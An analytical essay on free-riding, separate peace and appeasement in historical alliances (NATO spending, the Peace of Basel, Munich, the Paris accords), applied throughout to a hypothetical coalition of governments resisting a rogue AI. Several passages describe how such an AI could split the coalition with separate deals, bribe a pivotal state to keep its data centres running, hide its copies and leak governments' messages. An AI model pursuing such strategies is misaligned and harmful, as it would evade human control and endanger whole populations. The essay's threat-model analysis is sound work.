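Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model on 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9 per cent of its national income on defence, and small Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. With so few countries, this was barely statistically significant. The main exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share while fighting to keep its African colonies. Leaving it out raises the correlation to about 0.73.

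### Who free-rides?

The pattern soon faded, and the economist Todd Sandler and a colleague found that the correlation had fallen to 0.10 by 1975. Sandler argued that military forces yield joint products, some of which benefit every ally and some only the country that owns the forces. American nuclear missiles could deter attacks on all the allies, but tanks on the German border mainly protected Germany. From 1967 NATO planned to rely less on immediate nuclear retaliation, so members needed more of the forces that protected their own territory. *The Triple Entente and the Triple Alliance 1880-1914* (1990) applied the same idea to the alliances that fought the First World War. Their members mostly treated an ally's military effort as a complement to their own rather than a substitute, though there were several cases of free-riding.

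Plümper and Neumayer, in *Free-Riding in Alliances* (2015), objected to how both sides had used the evidence. The United States has worldwide military interests and would spend more than Denmark even if NATO did not exist, so a correlation between size and spending can't show who is free-riding. They looked instead at how 12 smaller allies changed their spending between 1956 and 1988 when the United States or the Soviet Union changed theirs. An ally would score 1 if it matched every American increase in percentage terms, or if it ignored American spending but matched Soviet spending whenever it grew faster than American spending. They called any ally that scored less than 1 a free-rider.

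By this standard, almost all of these allies were free-riding. Only Portugal clearly passed, though West Germany also did in one version of the test, which left out the Vietnam War years. The larger allies did no better than the smaller ones. Norway scored about 0.5, while Britain scored below zero, meaning its spending tended to move the wrong way. Britain was giving up an empire in those years, which may explain part of this, but its score stayed below zero when Plümper and Neumayer allowed for each country's own trend. Location mattered more than size, since allies other than Portugal free-rode less if they bordered a Soviet ally or lay within 150 miles of one by sea.

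Counting any score below 1 as free-riding is a strict test, since an ally that started with high spending and held it steady would fail. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, complains that it is unclear what the term means. The finding about size is easier to trust because studies using other methods reached similar results. Alley (2021) concluded that free-riding based on economic weight is unusual in alliances, perhaps because allies bargain over their contributions. Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023), in *Free riding in NATO after the Rise of Russia*, found that the size of a member's economy did not determine the share it spent on defence between 2009 and 2019.

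Bargaining could explain why some allies contributed far more than the model predicts. According to E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?*, American officials often threatened to withdraw troops unless an ally spent more. The threats worked on West Germany, which became one of NATO's highest spenders while hosting about 250,000 American soldiers. In the 1970s, the threats worked much better on South Korea than on Japan, although Japan's economy was 25 times larger. Unlike Japan, West Germany and South Korea each had an enemy across a land border.

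### The threat from Russia and the pressure from Washington

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that each member should spend at least 2 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. The agreement alone did little to raise spending. In 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and NATO's leaders turned the guideline into a formal pledge, the European members and Canada spent 1.4 per cent of their combined GDP on defence. By 2025 they were spending 2.3 per cent, according to NATO (2026). At a summit in The Hague that year, the members agreed to reach 5 per cent by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent is for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and up to 1.5 per cent is for related needs, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks. They will review the plan in 2029.

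The table compares Olson and Zeckhauser's figures with NATO's estimates of core defence spending for 2026, which Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026) reported in July. The 1964 figure for Germany covers only West Germany.

| Member | Share of national income, 1964 | Share of GDP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Germany | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| United Kingdom | 7.0% | 2.6% |
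| France | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Italy | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Belgium | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Greece | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Poland | not a member | 4.7% |
| Latvia | not a member | 4.9% |
| Estonia | not a member | 5.1% |
| Lithuania | not a member | 5.3% |

In 1964 the biggest economy spent the largest share, but in 2026 three of the smallest spend the largest shares. The top four all border Russia, and Greece, in fifth place, has a long-standing rivalry with Turkey, another NATO member. Olson and Zeckhauser had noticed that distrust between allies can make an alliance's forces larger, because each ally then has its own reasons to arm.

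Since 2014, Russia's behaviour and American complaints have both pushed NATO members to spend more on defence, so their effects are hard to separate. Geography provides the best evidence that the Russian threat affected spending. American presidents have pressed the whole alliance to spend more, so their pressure alone can't explain why Lithuania spends more than twice as much of its GDP on defence as Belgium. The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is further evidence. The United States sent more troops to Europe after the invasion, which should have encouraged its allies to free-ride. The Atlantic Council notes that European governments also had good economic reasons to spend less that year, yet many spent more.

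American pressure has probably done more than fear of Russia to raise the lowest contributions. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), from an Estonian research centre, counts 12 members that only just passed NATO's target of 2 per cent of GDP in 2025. A dozen governments in different parts of Europe are more likely to have reached almost the same figure because an American president kept complaining about allies that missed the target than because they feared Russia. The timing of the latest rise also suggests American pressure. The European members and Canada increased their spending by nearly 20 per cent in 2025, when Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine was already entering its fourth year and Donald Trump had just returned to office with doubts about defending allies that did not pay. Their share of NATO's total spending rose from 30 per cent in 2021 to an estimated 43 per cent in 2026.

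The two causes also strengthen each other. A threat to leave an ally undefended frightens it only if it has something to fear, as the contrast between South Korea and Japan suggests. Such a threat could backfire in a coalition against a rogue AI. NATO's eastern members had no offer from Moscow that they could trust, so they bought weapons when they doubted the Americans. A government that doubted its partners might instead accept an exemption if the AI had promised it one.

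Alliance members can miss even a precise spending target without being noticed for a while. In March 2026 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, reported that every member had reached the 2 per cent target in 2025 (Al-Monitor, 2026). Revised figures in July showed that Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic had not. Members of a coalition against an AI might have less time to find out who had not done their share.

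### Total effort, weakest links and best shots

Defeating a rogue AI would be a public good in the full sense, since it would protect even the countries that had helped the AI. But Olson and Zeckhauser's model also assumes that contributions add up, so that one ally can make up for another's shortfall. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that many public goods don't work like this and distinguished three cases.

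- **Total effort:** The result depends on the sum of all contributions, as in the example of the two allies.
- **Weakest link:** The result depends on the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall, so everyone's protection depends on the lowest stretch.
- **Best shot:** The result depends only on the largest contribution. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit is enough.

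The next table applies each case to the same two allies, with the same values and costs as before.

| Kind of good | Larger ally provides | Smaller ally provides | Defence they get | Defence that would be best for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 6 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best shot | 6 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

When protection depends on the weakest link, the smaller ally builds its wall no higher than 2, and the larger ally gains nothing by building any higher. The larger ally can do better by paying half of the smaller ally's costs. Both allies then want walls of height 4, with the larger paying 1 for each unit of its own wall and 0.5 for each unit of the smaller ally's.

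Cutting a rogue AI off from computers is mostly a weakest-link task. If every government but one shut down the data centres the AI was using, it could go on running in the last country. NATO could manage with Luxembourg spending 1.7 per cent of its income on defence, but a coalition against a rogue AI might fail if a server farm in Luxembourg stayed on. Each country with suitable data centres would be a pivotal state, whose choice alone would decide whether the shutdown succeeded. The AI would need to win over only one of them, and could choose whichever demanded least. Governments that expected this might not bother with the expense of shutting down their own data centres.

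The comparison with a sea wall is imperfect because each shutdown would do some good even if another government refused. An AI confined to one country would have less computing power and fewer places to hide, and that country would be an obvious target for the rest. A small state with few advanced chips could shelter the AI but might not be able to run it on a large scale.

The eradication of smallpox is an encouraging example of a weakest-link task, because the virus could have spread again from any country where it survived. Richer countries paid for part of the work in poorer ones. Despite the Cold War, the Soviet Union donated vaccine and the United States supplied money and experts. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The comparison is limited, though, because a rogue AI could reward states for not resisting it, and nobody was offering Somalia a reward for keeping the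 virus.

Finding a countermeasure is a best-shot task. One laboratory's vaccine against the AI's pathogen could protect everyone, as could one team's discovery of a flaw that made the AI easy to disable. Free-riding does less harm here, provided that at least one capable country values the result enough to pay for it and will share it. A great power might well do this in its own interest. If several countries could do the work, though, each might wait for another to start. Some duplication is worth paying for, because nobody can know which attempt will succeed. If three independent projects each have a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66 per cent.

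Much of the remaining work is closer to total effort. Producing vaccine doses, searching for hidden copies of the AI, destroying its factories and replacing damaged equipment all go faster with more help, whoever provides it. The shortfall that Olson and Zeckhauser's model predicts should appear in this work, and losing a large member would do the most damage here. If the AI made a separate deal with the larger ally in the example, the smaller ally would have only the 2 units it provided itself, instead of the 6 it used to get without contributing.

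A government can keep some protection to itself, such as hardened networks, backup power and stocks of medicine. If Sandler's argument holds here, states would readily pay for these. They could then feel safer and lose interest in tasks only a coalition can do. This is a greater risk with an AI than with the Soviet Union, because NATO's main shared benefit was deterrence, and nobody knows whether threats would deter an AI.

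### Knowing how much is enough

States may be able to overcome free-riding if they know exactly how much effort will avert a disaster. Suppose ten states must provide a total of 100 units of effort to stop an AI. A state loses 1 for each unit it provides, and every state loses 50 if the total falls short. If nine states provide 10 units each, the tenth should do the same, since it would lose 10 by contributing and 50 by refusing. But no state will want to contribute if it expects the others to do nothing. This makes the problem a stag hunt, in which states that trust one another can succeed.

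Now suppose the states know only that the amount needed is between 50 and 150, with every amount equally likely. Within that range, each unit reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 5 to the ten states together but only 0.5 to the state that pays 1 for it. As a group they do best by providing 150 units, but each state does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, so uncertainty has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

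The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in an experiment on climate change published in 2012. German students in groups of ten decided how many chips to contribute to a common fund, and could first make non-binding proposals and pledges. If the group contributed too few, every member lost money. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips, and most of these avoided the loss. Others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, and most of these failed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did far less harm than uncertainty about how many chips they needed.

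In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Groups often succeeded when the range was narrow, but cooperation collapsed once it was wide enough to make holding back the better choice for each player. In the example of the ten states, holding back also becomes the better choice when the range is wider than 50. If the states could narrow the range to between 80 and 120, each unit would reduce the chance of disaster by 2.5 percentage points and be worth 1.25 to the state that contributed it. No state would then gain by holding back while the others did their part.

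The students lost only a few euros each, and no one is deliberately hiding the climate's tipping points. A rogue AI would have strong reasons to hide how many copies of itself were running and how many data centres it could lose and still operate. Governments could narrow the range of estimates by pooling what they knew, but each would then have to admit how much of the AI's hardware was on its own territory.

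## Separate peace in wartime coalitions

A state makes a separate peace when it agrees with the enemy to leave a war while its partners fight on. This differs from free-riding, in which a state stays in the coalition but leaves most of the work to others. A separate peace is the closest historical parallel to a government that first resists a rogue AI and then settles with it.

Governments can also let their partners down without making a separate peace. The Dutch army surrendered to Germany in May 1940 after five days of fighting, but the Dutch government escaped to London and stayed in the war. Mello's *Paths towards coalition defection* (2019) studies democracies that withdrew early from the American-led coalition in Iraq. They left without asking the insurgents for anything in return. A state that changes sides goes further than making peace, because it joins the war against its former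 partners. Spain made peace with revolutionary France in 1795 and allied with it the next year.

France in June 1940 is a borderline case. The Germans had beaten its army, but it still had a fleet and an empire when it signed an armistice. Less than three months earlier, it had promised Britain that neither would make peace alone.

### When partners leave

Weisiger (2016), in *Exiting the Coalition*, argues that battlefield events strongly affect whether states abandon their partners during a war. A state that fights independently of its partners is more likely to leave because it is an attractive target for a wedge strategy, in which an enemy tries to split a coalition by offering one member better terms. If the state holds its own stretch of front, the enemy can stop attacking it and move the troops elsewhere. The enemy can hardly do this when the state's soldiers are mixed in with its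 partners' soldiers. Coalitions are also more likely to break up when the war is going badly for them.

The collapse of Germany's coalition in 1918 fits both parts of this argument. Bulgaria, which did most of the fighting on its side of the Macedonian front, signed an armistice on 29 September, two weeks after the Allies broke through there. The Ottoman Empire followed a month later. Austria-Hungary, which had put its armies under a joint command led by Germany in 1916, lasted until 3 November, eight days before Germany signed an armistice. But the Allies also broke through on these fronts in roughly that order, so we can't tell from the dates which condition mattered more.

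Most states resisting a rogue AI would fight independently in Weisiger's sense. Each would defend its own networks and shut down its own data centres, and the AI could easily stop attacking one while still attacking the rest.

Min (2022), in *Speaking with one voice*, analysed two centuries of wars between states and found that a coalition's readiness to negotiate depended on how evenly its members shared the fighting, as well as on its successes and failures. He compares coalitions to hunters in a stag hunt. Hunters who have surrounded the stag will probably keep going, while those it has repeatedly injured may look for rabbits instead. But hunters close to success may also race one another for the best meat.

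A winning coalition can therefore split too. Prussia and Italy fought Austria together in 1866, and Prussia won the decisive battle. It agreed terms with Austria in July while Italy was still trying to capture the Trentino, which the Italians then had to give up. A rogue AI that was close to defeat might likewise offer its technology to whichever government would protect it. That government would be tempted if it expected its partners to become its next rivals, as they might well do. According to *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, at least two members later went to war with each other in 12 of the 26 coalitions that had won wars since 1815.

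*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) estimates that states violated about a third of the alliances invoked by war over two hundred years. That figure includes allies that never joined the war as well as those that left it, so separate peace must be rarer. Reliability was lower after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, though a few closely related cases account for the drop. Research summarised by the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) found that an ally's reliability depended on its strategic situation and its opportunities to back out, rather than on its domestic institutions. If the same holds for a coalition against a rogue AI, democracies could not count on shared values to keep it together.

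### Leaving while still strong

Prussia went to war with revolutionary France alongside Austria in 1792. By 1794 it was close to free-riding, taking British money for an army that did little against the French. According to History of War's *Frederick William II of Prussia*, the king had realised by the end of that year that France was stronger than he had expected. He also wanted to concentrate on Poland, which Prussia was dividing up with Russia and Austria. Those partners threatened his interests there, and in January 1795 they secretly agreed how to divide what was left of Poland without consulting him.

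France gave Prussia easy terms in the Peace of Basel, signed on 5 April 1795. French troops left Prussian land east of the Rhine, and much of northern Germany became neutral. Prussia gave up its territory west of the lower Rhine, but a secret agreement promised compensation. Weapons and Warfare's *Barthélemy-Louis-Joseph Schérer* notes that this was to come from the lands of German church princes, who were not told. An AI might similarly promise one state part of a neighbour's territory.

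The other members of the coalition saw the treaty as a betrayal. StrategyPage's review of *The Lion at Dawn*, a book on British strategy in these years, calls Britain's subsidies to Prussia wasted. Spain made its own peace in July. Austria fought on until October 1797, when it had to give up territory west of the upper Rhine (Deutsches Historisches Museum, *The Peace of Basel, 1795*). That left Britain fighting alone, which *Collective Security and Coalition* (Jarrett, 2017) attributes partly to a shortage of like-minded allies.

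Prussia gained Warsaw in the final division of Poland and stayed at peace with France for eleven years. When it went to war again in 1806, Napoleon had already beaten Austria. He destroyed the Prussian army within weeks and took about half the country's territory the next year. Few people in 1795 could have foreseen Napoleon, so the king's decision to make peace looks worse in hindsight than it was. But the peace helped France defeat its enemies, including Prussia, one at a time.

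Egypt did better from its separate peace. It had attacked Israel together with Syria in October 1973, and by the late 1970s the Arab states were still formally at war with Israel but doing little fighting, so this case fits the definition less closely than the Peace of Basel does. Egypt could not afford another war, and riots over food prices had shaken its government in January 1977. Israel offered to return all of Sinai, which it had captured in 1967 and which was nearly three times its own size, if Egypt, its strongest enemy, would make peace.

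Egypt's peace treaty with Israel, signed on 26 March 1979, brought it Sinai, its oilfields and a great deal of American aid. The Arab League suspended Egypt for ten years. The harm to Syria lasted longer, because without Egypt it had no realistic hope of recovering the Golan Heights from Israel by force. In June 1982, six weeks after completing its withdrawal from Sinai, Israel invaded Lebanon without having to worry about a war on its southern border. No coalition of Arab states has gone to war with Israel since the treaty.

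The peace has lasted more than 45 years, partly because of its terms. Israel withdrew in stages over three years, so Egypt could check each step before the next. Egypt accepted limits on its forces in Sinai, which foreign observers monitored, but it kept its army and ended up with more territory than before. If Israel had broken its promise, Egypt could have gone back to war. A government that had given a rogue AI chips and electricity would find it much harder to start resisting again.

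### Leaving after defeat

Russia's army was falling apart when the Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917. They first proposed a general peace to all the warring countries, but Russia's allies did not respond. Lenin feared that more fighting would destroy the revolution, while Germany wanted to free its troops for an attack in the west before the Americans arrived in large numbers.

Germany's first terms would have taken Poland, Lithuania and part of Latvia from Russia. Leon Trotsky, who led the Russian delegation, tried to stop fighting without making a deal. He refused to sign and announced that Russia was leaving the war anyway. This worked only until the Germans resumed their advance, covering about 150 miles in five days. Under the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, signed on 3 March 1918, Russia also lost Ukraine, Finland, Estonia and the rest of Latvia. It gave up about a third of its population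 and nearly nine-tenths of its coal mines.

Romania had relied on Russian troops, so it also had to make peace. Germany moved dozens of divisions west and attacked in France on 21 March. In response, the Allies gave French general Ferdinand Foch authority to coordinate their armies, so Russia's departure brought the remaining partners closer together. Germany left about a million soldiers in the east to hold what it had won, which reduced the military value of the deal.

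Italy was in equally poor shape when it left the Axis. After the Allies landed in Sicily in July 1943, the king dismissed Mussolini and appointed Marshal Pietro Badoglio, who publicly promised to fight on beside Germany while secretly negotiating with the Allies. The Allies offered him little except an end to their attacks and a hint of milder treatment if Italy helped them. Badoglio feared German revenge and wanted a large Allied landing near Rome first, but the Allies did not trust him enough to tell him where or when they would land.

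Italy signed an armistice on 3 September, and General Eisenhower announced it five days later, before Badoglio felt ready. The king and Badoglio fled Rome and left the army without clear orders. Hitler had suspected for months that Italy would defect and had moved more troops into the country. The Germans disarmed about a million Italian soldiers, deported some 600,000 of them to camps and set up a new government under Mussolini in the north. Germany had to replace Italian garrisons in the Balkans and fight in Italy for another 20 months. Badoglio's government changed sides in October and declared war on Germany.

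Italy suffered mainly because Germany, its former partner, already had an army in the country. States resisting a rogue AI could also punish a state that was about to settle with it, perhaps by seizing or bombing that state's data centres, if they found out in time. That could deter a government from making a deal, but it could also lead one that had already begun talks to ask the AI for protection.

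Prussia and Egypt got much better terms than Russia and Italy because they still posed a serious threat, and their enemies were willing to make concessions to remove it. Four famous cases can't establish a rule, but the difference makes sense. If a government thinks the coalition against an AI is likely to fail, it has a reason to settle early, while the AI will still offer concessions in return for the government's neutrality.

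### Promises to stay

At least three of these four states had promised not to leave their coalitions. The Arab League resolved in 1950 that no member would make a separate peace with Israel. Italy, Germany and Japan promised one another in December 1941 that none would make peace alone with Britain or the United States. Russia made a similar agreement with Britain and France on 5 September 1914, which also required each to consult the others before proposing peace terms.

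The 1914 pledge came just after Germany had destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg, while German troops were close to Paris. If either France or Russia had dropped out, the other would have faced most of the German army. The pledge gave each government some reassurance that its partner was not about to leave, and in a stag hunt such reassurance can be enough to sustain cooperation.

Promises about the spoils of war also helped keep the Allies together. In 1917 Emperor Charles of Austria secretly offered to support France's claim to Alsace-Lorraine in return for peace. The talks failed partly because Britain and France had promised Austrian territory to Italy, and Charles would not give up enough of it. In April 1918 the French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, published a letter from Charles about the offer, and the embarrassed emperor had to bind himself more closely to Germany. Here exposure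 pushed a wavering partner back into its coalition, but a rogue AI could leak a government's private messages to make its partners distrust that government.

On 1 January 1942 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China signed the Declaration by United Nations, and 22 other governments signed the next day. They promised to use their full resources against the Axis countries with which they were at war, and not to make a separate armistice or peace. The wording allowed the Soviet Union to stay out of the war with Japan.

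Roosevelt went further in January 1943, after meeting Churchill at Casablanca, and announced that the Allies would demand unconditional surrender. Stalin had stayed away and was angry that his partners had not yet invaded France. Two months earlier, the Americans had made a deal in North Africa with Admiral Darlan, a senior figure in the French government that cooperated with Germany, which raised doubts about whom they might bargain with next. Roosevelt made the new demand partly to assure Stalin that the United States and Britain would not settle with Hitler.

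A demand for unconditional surrender is easier for partners to monitor than a promise to seek reasonable terms, because any discussion of terms violates it, however fair the terms are. But the demand may also make the enemy fight longer, and historians still disagree about how much it prolonged German resistance in the Second World War. It also did not end suspicion among the Allies. In spring 1945 Stalin accused the Americans and British of negotiating behind his back when their agents met an SS general in Switzerland to discuss the surrender of German forces in Italy.

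The prospect of victory probably did more than these promises to keep the Allies together. By early 1943 they were winning, and a partner that left would have given up its share of the victory. Russia in 1917, France in 1940 and Italy in 1943 had made similar promises but broke them when they saw little hope of winning.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a pledge could matter and still fail. Suppose a state values victory at 10, a separate peace at 4 and defeat at 0, and loses 2 by fighting on, whatever the outcome. It should stay in the war if its chance of victory is above 60 per cent. If breaking a pledge would lose it 1 in loans or trust, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. The pledge directly changes the decision only when the chance of victory is between those two figures. It can have a larger effect if it convinces the partners that all of them will stay, because that raises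 the chance of victory.

A government may also sign a pledge while planning to escape it. In June 1944 Finland needed German weapons to stop a Soviet offensive, so President Risto Ryti promised Hitler in a personal letter that he would not make a separate peace. Finland got the weapons, Ryti resigned in early August, and his successor said the promise did not bind him. Finland signed an armistice with the Soviet Union in September.

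Distrust of the enemy can hold a coalition together even when hope of victory is weak. Britain's prospects were poor in the summer of 1940, and its war cabinet had discussed in late May whether to explore peace terms through Mussolini. Churchill argued that Hitler could not be trusted and that any settlement would leave Germany dominating Europe. The Soviet Union had even less reason to believe a German offer after Germany invaded it in June 1941. Hitler had made a separate peace unattractive by breaking earlier agreements, so a rogue AI that wanted to divide its opponents would have good reason to keep its own.

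### Time, visibility and survival

Coalition partners could usually see whether an ally's army was still fighting, even if they missed its secret talks. Germany, for example, saw enough in Italy to prepare for the armistice. A state that made a separate deal with an AI might do nothing more visible than leave a data centre running, and its partners might not discover the deal until they had lost.

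The states that left also had time to bargain. France and Prussia negotiated for months, and Egypt's treaty came 16 months after President Sadat flew to Jerusalem to open talks. Even Badoglio had more than five weeks. Coalitions also tend to be slow. In an analysis of 255 international crises since the Second World War, Chiba (2019) found that military coalitions lengthened crises by about 284 days. An AI could give each government a few hours to accept a deal, which would leave little time to consult allies but also little time to check the offer.

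Most of these governments expected their countries to survive defeat, which made it easier both to leave a war and to risk fighting on. Russia even got out of the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk after eight months, when the allies it had abandoned defeated Germany. A government facing a rogue AI could not count on its country surviving, whether it made a deal or kept fighting.

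## Buying peace with a smaller state

Prussia and Russia both gave up their own territory to make a separate peace. Strong states can sometimes lose less by making a sacrifice deal, in which they satisfy a threatening power with something that belongs to a weaker state.

Appeasement means making concessions in the hope of avoiding a conflict. A government that appeases with its own assets, as the United States did when it paid Algiers, has to decide whether peace is worth what it gives up. In a sacrifice deal, the governments that decide bear little of the loss, which falls mostly on a smaller state. This differs from a neutral compromise, in which an outsider helps both sides find terms and the smaller state is free to refuse them. The victim of a sacrifice deal often signs too, so its signature is weak evidence that it agreed freely. A better test is what would have happened to it if it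 had refused.

Suppose two large states would each lose 2 by resisting a demand for a province that is worth 10 to its owner. They save 4 in total by giving the province away, and the owner loses 10. The owner would never sell for 4, so the deal is possible only if the large states can ignore or overrule the owner.

### Munich, 1938

Czechoslovakia had about three million German-speaking citizens, most of them in the Sudetenland, along its borders with Germany and Austria. In 1938 Hitler demanded the region and prepared to invade. France had promised to defend Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union had promised to help if France did so first. Britain had made no such promise, but France did not want to fight without British support.

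On 15 September the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany to hear Hitler's terms. Four days later, Britain and France proposed that Czechoslovakia give up the districts where most people were German. Czechoslovakia refused. Early on 21 September, the British and French envoys warned President Edvard Beneš that his country would have to fight alone if he kept refusing, and his government gave in. Hitler then demanded more, insisting on sending in his army by 1 October. Czechoslovakia mobilised, and war seemed close until Hitler agreed to a conference.

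Hitler, Mussolini, Chamberlain and the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, met in Munich on 29 September without inviting the Soviet Union. Two Czechoslovak diplomats waited in a hotel and received the text after the four leaders had settled it. German troops occupied the Sudetenland in the first ten days of October. Britain and France promised to guarantee Czechoslovakia's new borders, while Germany and Italy said they would do so later and never did. Poland and Hungary soon took Czechoslovak territory as well.

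The Sudetenland contained most of Czechoslovakia's border defences. Taran, a Ukrainian drone instructor who has written about Munich, describes them as thousands of concrete bunkers and artillery positions. The line was unfinished and weak along the border with Austria, which Germany had annexed in March, but Czechoslovakia had nothing comparable further back. Its main arms factories, at Plzeň and Brno, remained on its side of the new border with little to protect them.

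Hitler had said that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe and that he wanted no Czechs. He also signed a declaration with Chamberlain that their two peoples wished never to go to war with each other again. On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands almost without a fight. By Hitler's count, they seized 469 tanks, more than 1,500 aircraft and over a million rifles. Germany then used the Czech arms factories, and more than a tenth of the tanks that invaded France in 1940 were Czech-built. Chamberlain told Parliament that Britain's guarantee of Czechoslovakia's borders no longer applied because the state had ceased to exist when Slovakia declared independence the day before.

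### A failure of nerve or a purchase of time?

In an article on the period, Diamond quotes Hitler's biographer Ian Kershaw on how appeasement came to look like "the purblind feebleness of politicians unwilling to stand up to an evil dictator". Chamberlain's words support part of this view. After his first meeting with Hitler, he wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler could be relied on to keep his word.

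Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent war permanently. In their view, the leaders believed that the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favour by 1936 and that British rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade, so appeasement was mainly a way to delay war until then. Other historians disputed this reading in *Correspondence* (Barros, Imlay and colleagues, 2009). Both readings can be partly true, since a prime minister may hope that a promise will hold while building fighters in case it doesn't.

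Whether the delay helped is a separate question from whether Britain intended it.

| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| British squadrons with modern fighters | about 5 | about 26 |
| British radar | a few stations around the Thames estuary | a chain from the south coast to Scotland |
| Czechoslovak army | more than 30 divisions | none, with its weapons in German hands |
| Soviet Union | allied with France and Czechoslovakia | party to a pact with Germany |

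The delay greatly strengthened Britain's air defences, and the new fighters and radar stations were crucial in 1940. Britain also entered the war with a more united public and firmer support from countries such as Canada. On land, the delay probably helped Germany more. In 1938 Germany would have had to use most of its army against Czechoslovakia, leaving only about a dozen divisions to face France. It is hard to know how well France would have used that opportunity, since it did very little with a similar one when Germany invaded Poland. Czechoslovakia had to give up its defences for the sake of the delay, and it lost its independence before the delay was over.

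### One challenger or several

Critics of appeasement usually argue that a state that yields to one challenger invites others. Record, an American defence analyst, thinks the appeasement of Nazi Germany has influenced American decisions to use force since 1945 more than any other event.

Economists formalised the argument using a chain of shops that faces a possible competitor in each of many towns, one after another. A price war in any one town would cost the chain more than sharing the market. If everyone knows this, the chain will not fight in the last town, because it has no later competitors to scare off. The competitor in the second-to-last town can work this out and isn't afraid either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first town. In 1982 Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts showed that a small doubt can reverse this result. If competitors think the chain might like fighting,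 the chain profits from fighting early because this keeps them unsure.

The argument assumes that the chain has enough resources to fight everywhere. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, shows that the case against concessions fails for a state with several challengers and limited resources, because it may have to appease one challenger to keep enough strength to deter the rest. In his models, the state can deter its challengers in equilibrium under some conditions. But when fighting would use up much of its resources, or when the stakes are either high or low, every equilibrium involves appeasement.

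Suppose a great power has 10 units of force and needs 6 to hold off each of two challengers. The first challenger wants something worth 3 to the great power, and the second wants something worth 8. If the great power fights the first, it uses up 6 units, can't stop the second and loses 8. If it gives in to the first, it loses 3 and has enough force left to deter the second. Even if its weakness tempts the second to attack, and it loses another 4 defeating that attack, its total loss of 7 is still less than 8. If it had 12 units, it could hold off both, and the concession would be a mistake.

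Britain made such a choice around 1900, when it was worried about Germany and could not risk a quarrel with the United States as well. It gave way to Washington in several disputes, including one over Alaska's border with Canada. In 1903 the British member of a six-man tribunal sided with the three Americans against the two Canadians, who refused to sign the decision. The policy worked well for Britain, but Canada bore part of the loss.

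If there is only one challenger, neither argument applies in its usual form, because the state has no other front to save its strength for and no other challengers to deter. It should instead consider whether the concession will make this challenger more dangerous. Fearon's model of repeated demands, in which each concession improves the coercer's chances in a war, fits this case better. Conceding to gain time can still be worthwhile, but only if the state grows fast enough to make up for what it gave away.

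Suppose two allies have a combined strength of 10, a small partner has 3 and the challenger has 10. If they fight now, the three have an advantage of 13 to 10. If the allies give up the partner, and the challenger gains 2 from the partner's factories and another 2 from its own rearmament, the challenger's strength rises to 14. The allies then have to grow from 10 to more than 18 to recover the original ratio.

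Britain in 1938 fitted neither model neatly. Its military chiefs had warned that it could not fight Germany, Italy and Japan at once, which is the situation Treisman describes. But Britain strengthened Germany, by far the most dangerous of the three.

### The Paris accords of 1973

In October 1972, after years of war in Vietnam, the American negotiator Henry Kissinger and his North Vietnamese counterpart, Le Duc Tho, agreed on a draft peace. It let more than 100,000 North Vietnamese soldiers stay in South Vietnam while the Americans went home. South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, had played no part in the talks and rejected the draft when Kissinger brought it to him. President Nixon privately promised Thieu that the United States would respond with full force if the North broke the agreement. Nixon also warned that he would sign without Thieu if necessary and that American aid would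 then stop.

Thieu gave in, and all the parties signed on 27 January 1973. American troops left within 60 days and American prisoners came home. That summer Congress banned further American combat in Indochina, and it later cut aid to the South. North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975, and the United States did not intervene.

The accords were partly a separate peace, because the United States was leaving a war in which it had suffered heavy losses. They were also a sacrifice deal, because the Northern troops endangered South Vietnam and not the United States. Nixon and Kissinger later blamed Congress for preventing them from enforcing the terms. Critics think the two men expected the South to fall and wanted only a decent interval before it did. On either account, Thieu had depended on a promise that Nixon could not guarantee on his own.

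### The bargaining over Ukraine, 2025–2026

In November 2025 the United States proposed a 28-point plan to end Russia's war on Ukraine. According to Axios' *Trump's full 28-point Ukraine-Russia peace plan* (2025), President Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff drafted it in consultation with a Russian envoy and discussed it with Ukraine's national security adviser. Ukraine would withdraw from the part of the Donetsk region it still held, which would become a demilitarised zone recognised as Russian territory but closed to Russian troops. Ukraine would also limit its army to 600,000 people and give up joining NATO. In return, it would get money for rebuilding and the promise of a coordinated military response to another invasion.

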